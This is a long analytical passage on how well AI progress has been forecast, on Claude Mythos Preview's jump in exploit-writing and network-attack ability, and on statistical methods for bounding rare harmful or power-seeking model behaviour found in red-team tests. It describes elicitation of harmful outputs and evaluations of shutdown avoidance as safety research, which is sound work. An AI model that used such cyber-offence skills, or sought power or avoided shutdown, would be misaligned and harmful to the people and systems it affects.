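Analysts can also test the whole forecast distribution by finding the percentile at which the true result fell for each question. If the forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, did this for 69 questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019.

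Taken together, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, benchmark scores tended to come out higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers came out lower. The difference was statistically significant. Prieto doubts that some of the other indicators are very informative about AI progress, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. The two kinds of error don't cancel in a safety margin, because a developer who has underestimated a model's hacking ability isn't helped by having overestimated the number of new preprints.

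The forecasters in a survey for 2025 did much better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and asked them to predict end-of-year scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. A little over a third of participants also gave an optional 80% interval. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

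| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
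| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Pooled across the five benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the result about 81% of the time. Median forecasts were close to the results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead without generally underestimating progress.

This evidence has limits. The 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, so they are much better evidence of how forecasters differ than of how often results fall outside their forecasts. The OSWorld result was also revised upwards from 66.3% after Epoch AI first published, so the 85.8% may be based on the earlier result. Coverage was worst on Cybench, which is the closest of the five benchmarks to measuring a dangerous ability. The median forecast there was 20 points too low, so most of the 30% of intervals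 that missed presumably ended below the result.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was close partly because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* show that 275 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard made their forecasts after the o3 announcement.

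The participants were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

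Some forecasts of AI capability have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a very rapid takeoff, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the finding is unfavorable to them. The scenario describes a single course of events rather than a probability distribution, so its coverage cannot be calculated. Still, it was closer to an upper bound than many formal 95th percentiles were, except on OpenAI's revenue, which slightly exceeded its prediction.

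### Two forecasts about biology

Forecasts in two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute erred in opposite directions within a single field. One of them, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The error matters for safety because the median expert thought such an ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

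The second study tested practical help in a molecular biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks, and gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecasts were that 27% of the group with language models and 12% of the group without them would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists' median forecast for the group with language models was 40%, which was further off than the superforecasters' 16%.

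Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. The laboratory result is reassuring about the average novice using models from mid-2025, but it is less informative about an upper bound, since a more skilled user might get much more out of the same models.

### Forecasts for 2026

More recent forecasts of scores have again tended to be too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May,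 while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Reaching the median forecast early doesn't by itself show that anyone's upper tail was wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, gave an explicit range for the longest task that a model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. No recorded result had exceeded her original range when she revised it, and it's possible that none ever will. METR had so few long tasks left that its 95% confidence interval for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,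 which is wider than Cotra's original range.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the same panel in October. In August 2025, Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of Todd's five forecasts were within his stated intervals, and the other two were much too low. Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimated that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

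Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on who was asked. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Later in 2025, most members of the institute's panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

### Why forecasts were too low

Forecasters may have anchored on the current score, starting from it and adjusting too little. Hypermind displayed the current record beside each question, and one contestant suspected that this pulled the less informed forecasts down. In the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast for the same date went from too low to slightly too high when o3 raised the record. This shift is consistent with anchoring, but o3 was also evidence of how fast models could improve, so forecasters were right to respond to it. The shift therefore can't show how much of the earlier error came from anchoring.

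Some forecasters ignored trends. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' reasons and found that many of those who underestimated Cybench hadn't extrapolated its past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, though this result covers all subjects, and many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities. According to Todd, another mistake is to add a fixed number of points when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. In that case, a score that rose from 2% to 4% would next rise to 8%, and a forecaster who adds another two points will soon be far behind.

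Extrapolating the trend isn't enough either. Cotra extrapolated from six years of time horizons and added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Todd thinks it had sped up since 2024, and that forecasters unsure whether this would last settled on a rate between the old and the new. This is a reasonable way to choose a central estimate, but the upper tail should have included the faster rate and some further acceleration.

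In 2021, MATH had hardly any trend to extrapolate. The early results came from models that didn't write out their reasoning step by step, and almost nobody had tried to improve them. New methods can produce large jumps in that situation. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who had looked at such cases might still have put the median for MATH near 13%, but would have given a score of 50% a real chance. Steinhardt's more successful forecasts for 2023 began with a list of specific improvements that researchers might make. He expected only some of them to happen, and most did.

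Lack of effort probably mattered less. Twenty dollars is little reward for careful work, but Samotsvety was well paid and still expected slower progress. The Metaculus tournament also had prizes, and its forecasts scored worse than the site's average.

Finally, people may remember the forecasts that missed and forget the rest. MATH and MMLU were in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, so the two best-known pieces of evidence partly reflect the same surprise. The choice of benchmarks also favours upward surprises, because researchers build tests that current models fail, and a score that starts at 2% can rise by 90 points but can't fall far. But selection can't account for everything, because the contest organisers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, and Prieto found the same bias across the Metaculus tournament's benchmark questions.

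The bias therefore looks systematic when generalists forecast benchmark scores, and weaker or absent among people who follow AI closely. The laboratory trial shows that it doesn't extend to every measure of progress. There is a good case for correcting it, but the size of the correction is hard to determine because the record covers only about five years and many of the forecasting errors share a cause.

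A wider range is also of limited use in forecasting benchmark scores. In 2022 Steinhardt, who had practised calibration, set his 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 97.5%. That may well have been the right figure, but it is so close to a perfect score that, as an upper bound, it excludes almost no possible scores.

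## Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it could also write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, with very little human guidance. Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could have used these skills as easily as defenders, although its written safety policy did not require it to do so.

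Instead, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

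The most widely quoted result came from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also solved, on every attempt, all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, the hacking benchmark on which forecasters had underestimated progress in 2025.

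Anyone following the trend would have expected some improvement by April 2026. A safety margin has to cover the amount by which Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the trend.

### How Epoch AI arrived at seven months

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index of hacking ability. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, which would make a plain average misleading, so the method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on a single scale. Epoch AI also adjusted for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers thought that only 60% to 70% of its tasks were possible in the default setting, so the index treats 65% on that benchmark as a perfect score.

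Since early 2025, the scores plotted against release date have followed a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, which would have reached the same score around November 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

At first the two models had looked much closer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

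Epoch AI gives two reasons why such comparisons were misleading. Some evaluators had tested an early version, saved during training, that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. The gap between them showed on harder tests that appeared after the release. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level of one of these tests, ExploitBench, on 21 of 41 flaws. No other model with the same set-up reached that level on any flaw.

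The seven-month figure applies mainly to exploiting known flaws. No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding new flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the June figure at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement.

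These counts could rise because the model is better or because the search is bigger. An organisation that quadruples its spending on scans will find more flaws even with last year's model, and Project Glasswing came with a large increase in spending. Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but other AI scanners had already checked curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

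### AISI's trend before and after the release

AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, as METR does for software tasks, and uses an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. In a one-year forecast, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

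AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures how much the fitted rate depends on any single model but, like a confidence interval, does not measure how far the next model might land from the trend line.

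AISI could not measure the new distance precisely either. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI considers low but uses to keep models comparable. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

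An explicit upper bound from April also failed. Anthropic had written that the model's failure to complete a simulated attack on operational technology within a token limit set an upper bound on the size of the improvement. Operational technology is the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a failure on a simulation of this kind, called Cooling Tower, but warned against reading much into it because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office systems. By May, a newer checkpoint tested by AISI had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the 32-step attack in six. The April result bounded only one version of the model, under the tested conditions.

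### Reasons to doubt the size of the jump

Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic, which sells the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details others would need to check the flaws, because more than 99% of them were still unpatched. The Glasswing partners who praised the model had received free credits.

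The Firefox figure also overstates the difference. In the system card's version of the test, which had 250 trials, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic more carefully concludes that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. That is still a clear improvement, but a much less dramatic one than 181 against two.

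The choice of tests is harder to settle. A large part of the lead on Epoch AI's index comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated attacks and SCONE-bench, a test on financial software. Anthropic helped to develop SCONE-bench and worked with the researchers behind ExploitGym and ExploitBench. It also ran the Mythos Preview trials on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, although the ExploitBench researchers verified their results. Leaving these tests out would bias the index the other way, because the older tests are too easy to show a large gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to last for years are saturated within months.

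Anthropic had the same difficulty with an index of general capability that it built from its own benchmarks. The rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend line. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

Greater effort at elicitation probably explains less of Mythos Preview's lead. AISI gave the models in its time-horizon tests the same token limit, and Mythos Preview was still far above the trend. But newer models gain more from large token budgets, so part of any lead measured with large budgets depends on the budget as well as the model.

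AISI's results and the separate rise of GPT-5.5 make it hard to dismiss Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability as publicity. AISI later counted the two models among the largest advances since it began testing. The size of the jump remains uncertain because the interval is wide, from three to 13 months.

### A bound built from past deviations

A developer can try to allow for such jumps with a residual-based bound. A residual is the distance between a model's score and the trend line. The developer extends the line to the next release date and adds an upper quantile of past residuals:

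$$U(t) = a + b\,t + q$$

Here $a + b\,t$ is the trend's value at date $t$, and $q$ is, for example, the 95th percentile of the residuals. Dividing $q$ by the slope $b$ gives the margin in months.

Epoch AI publishes a more elaborate bound of this kind for its index of general capability. The trend line runs through the scores of 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and it rises by 14 points a year. On 9 April 2026, the line was at 159.6 and the top of the 90% prediction interval (the 95th percentile) was at 164.2. The 4.6-point difference equals a little under four months of progress. The table compares this bound with simpler margins calculated from the same 13 scores.

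| Basis of the margin, April 2026 | Months above the trend |
|---|---|
| Largest past residual (OpenAI's o1) | 1.4 |
| Ordinary regression, 95th percentile | 1.9 |
| Ordinary regression, 99th percentile | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's interval, 95th percentile | 3.9 |

Epoch AI's margin is twice that of the ordinary regression at the same percentile because it also allows for uncertainty in the scores. None of the four margins would have covered a seven-month lead, although the two largest are close to or above three months, the low end of Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview. The margins also rely on hindsight, since two of the 13 models came out after 7 April.

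A margin for general capability may not suit hacking. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in hacking, but on the general index it was 1.5 points below the trend line, or about a month behind. A developer therefore needs residuals for the specific ability, and there are fewer of those than for general capability.

The number of months also depends on which trend the developer chooses. Before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. At that rate, 4.6 points would be about nine months of progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, so recent models would look further ahead of a line fitted to the whole record than of one fitted to the last two years.

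A more basic problem is that a dozen past models are too few to determine a 99th percentile. Suppose that in one world no model ever lands more than two months above the trend, and that a second world is the same except that one release in fifty lands seven months above it. The 99th percentile is at most two months in the first world and seven in the second. But twelve models from the second world have a 78% chance of including no such jump, in which case their record looks just like one from the first. Using the largest of the twelve residuals as the bound doesn't help either, since the next model would have a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding it. A developer would need about 300 models to have a 95% chance of seeing even one result beyond the 99th percentile.

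In hindsight, a margin of seven months would have just covered Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview, and covering the top of the 90% interval would have taken 13 months. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, tasks become 2.8 times longer in seven months and 6.8 times longer in 13, so a developer with a 13-month margin would have to stop when the trend reached about a seventh of the task length the developer considered dangerous. Mythos Preview also attracted attention because it was so far ahead, so its lead is a poor guide to how often such jumps occur.

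The jump might have been less surprising to someone who knew how large the model was. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend once one accounts for elapsed time and the renewed ability to build bigger models, though he regards that ability as effectively a break in itself. A trend fitted only to release dates ignores size. A developer that knows its next model will be much larger than the last should include size in the forecast, because the residuals of past models are no longer a fair sample of how far the next one might fall from the trend.

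## Predicting rare model behaviours from small tests

Developers can't lengthen the record of past models, but they can run a single model as often as their budget allows. Even so, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluators typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send deployed models billions a day. A behaviour that never appears in testing could therefore appear daily after release, even if the model and the kinds of prompt it receives stay the same.

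### When a test finds nothing

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that none of their trial participants had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

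After 300 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is 0.99%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 successes. The test result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million attempts without a success. Even at that rate, a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in a million uses is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 million such attempts, far more than the number of uses in the deployment itself.

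These figures assume independent attempts, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will tend to refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful output gives an upper limit of 0.57%. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as roughly 153 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to about 2%.

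Attempts by human testers are even less independent. A hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each is based on the reply to the last.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more than ordinary queries do, but there is no large public collection of attacks with which to check this. Better elicitation can also make a limit obsolete, because it changes the rate being estimated.

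### Statistical tests of absence

A developer usually wants to know whether a model's success rate is below some threshold $p_0$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the rate is at least $p_0$, and abandons the assumption only if it makes the observed results improbable. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the condition at the 5% level is

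$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

For a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 trials if none succeeds, 473 if one does and 628 if two do.

A longer test that tolerates one success is less likely to fail a safe model. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would pass the 299-trial test 74% of the time and the 473-trial test 92% of the time. But the evaluator has to choose the test in advance, because starting with 299 trials and extending to 473 after a success gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

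Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator tracks the probability of the results at a low rate, say 0.1%, divided by their probability at the 1% threshold. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator declares the capability absent if the ratio reaches 18, and stops without declaring it absent if the ratio falls to about 0.1. With these limits, a model at the threshold passes about 5% of the time and a model at the low rate fails about 10% of the time. A run without any successes ends after 320 trials, compared with 473 for the fixed test. The paper reports that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

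Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, which makes an error more likely. If ten independent capabilities were all exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% standard by the number of capabilities, so with ten, each test has to meet a 0.5% standard, which takes 528 trials without a success instead of 299. The paper also covers the Simes correction, which is less strict because it relaxes the standard step by step from the strongest result to the weakest.

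Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered. There were too few trials to rule out the capabilities at the rates implied by the accompanying policy statements. The tests could easily have missed the capabilities, but this doesn't mean the models had them.

The table gives Kaur's calculations of the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful outputs produces none during a test.

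| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such suites are good enough for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, but nearly useless for harms that occur once in 10,000.

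A more searching test can take less work than a bigger one. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful outputs is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To establish the 90% figure, the evaluator has to try the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them.

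### From yes-or-no results to probabilities

Counting successes doesn't show how likely each failed prompt was to succeed. One prompt might succeed once in 50 attempts and another once in ten million, but if each fails in its only trial, the evaluator records the same result for both. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour being tested. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling many responses or, for one exact response, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

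In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit the behaviour. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts should be near the level that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds. The aim is to predict that level from a test of perhaps 1,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.

| Elicitation probability | Score |
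|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | −3.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 10% | −0.83 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a rising line drawn through probabilities would eventually give impossible values. The score has no upper limit, and every score converts back into a valid probability through $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

### Why the tail becomes a straight line

The next step uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use for floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, which correspond to a negative, zero or positive shape $\xi$ in the rainfall formula. Jones and colleagues assume a shape of zero, called the Gumbel distribution. With location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds $x$ is

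$$S(x) = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

Far out in the tail, the term $\varepsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$ is tiny, and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ is almost exactly $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\ln S(x) \approx -\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}$$

which is a straight line in $x$. The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution, provided that their maximum tends towards one.

The case for a shape parameter of zero rests partly on an analogy. During training, the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation and might follow the same pattern. Even if they are right about the shape, the line may not be quite straight. The maximum of normally distributed values, for example, also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, which has a shape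 parameter of zero, but the logarithm of a normal tail keeps bending downwards.

To fit the line, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores in a test of $m$ prompts and gives the $i$-th highest an exceedance probability of $i/(m+1)$. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these run from 1/1,001 to 10/1,001. Ordinary least squares then gives the $a$ and $b$ in $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the predicted highest score among $n$ prompts:

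$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore raises the score by the same amount. Suppose the fitted line gives −1.9 for one prompt in 100 and −1.5 for one in 1,000.

| Number of prompts | Predicted highest score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.1 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably not see the behaviour, because even the most effective prompt produces it only about once in 90 attempts. Among 100,000 prompts, the most effective one should produce it about once in seven or eight attempts.

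### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base models behind them. For each of 19 subjects, a language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful information. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment set.

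For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set and calculates the highest score to expect among $n$ prompts. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
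| The same, from evaluation sets of 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, from evaluation sets of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of these forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of more than 3,000.

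A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is much better than the log-normal model, but a 95% upper bound should be too low only 5% of the time. The straight-line method gives a central estimate of the extreme, with some tendency to err on the high side.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that sampled whole responses from a newer model and counted any response containing the key information. Their average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also varied a model's system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In that test, the forecast of the highest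 probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal model.

The log-normal model underestimates the tail because ordinary prompts determine the fit. Suppose 980 of 1,000 test prompts are ordinary and 20 use an unusually effective approach. The mean and standard deviation mostly describe the 980, while the ten highest scores probably all come from the 20. Under a normal curve, the highest score also rises more slowly as prompts get rarer. It rises by 0.63 standard deviations between one prompt in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and by only 0.55 with the next tenfold increase. More data doesn't help if the curve has the wrong shape. The log-normal model's error in forecasting how many prompts would exceed a set probability grew from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten as the evaluation set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000.

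### Where the straight line fails

The forecast assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as those in real use. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test can supply representative prompts, but acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways once they learn what it can do. The forecast also assumes that users don't adapt. An attacker who revises a prompt after every refusal will soon send prompts unlike any in the test.

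A third assumption is that the ten highest test scores already belong to the extreme tail. If the effective approach appears in one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 50, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, even if it fits the scores well.

This seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. That extrapolation is much shorter than most in the original paper.

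Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into noise, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of prompt that the test missed. The noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the highest test scores are, on average, rarer than the usual convention assumes, which makes the fitted scores rise too fast. This may partly explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. It would be risky to treat this excess as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail, and a missing kind of prompt can easily outweigh it.

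Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its behaviour is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the prompts into a small set and a large one, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting behaviour on the large set from the small one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needed prompts of the rare kind, so it offers little protection against an attack that nobody has thought of.

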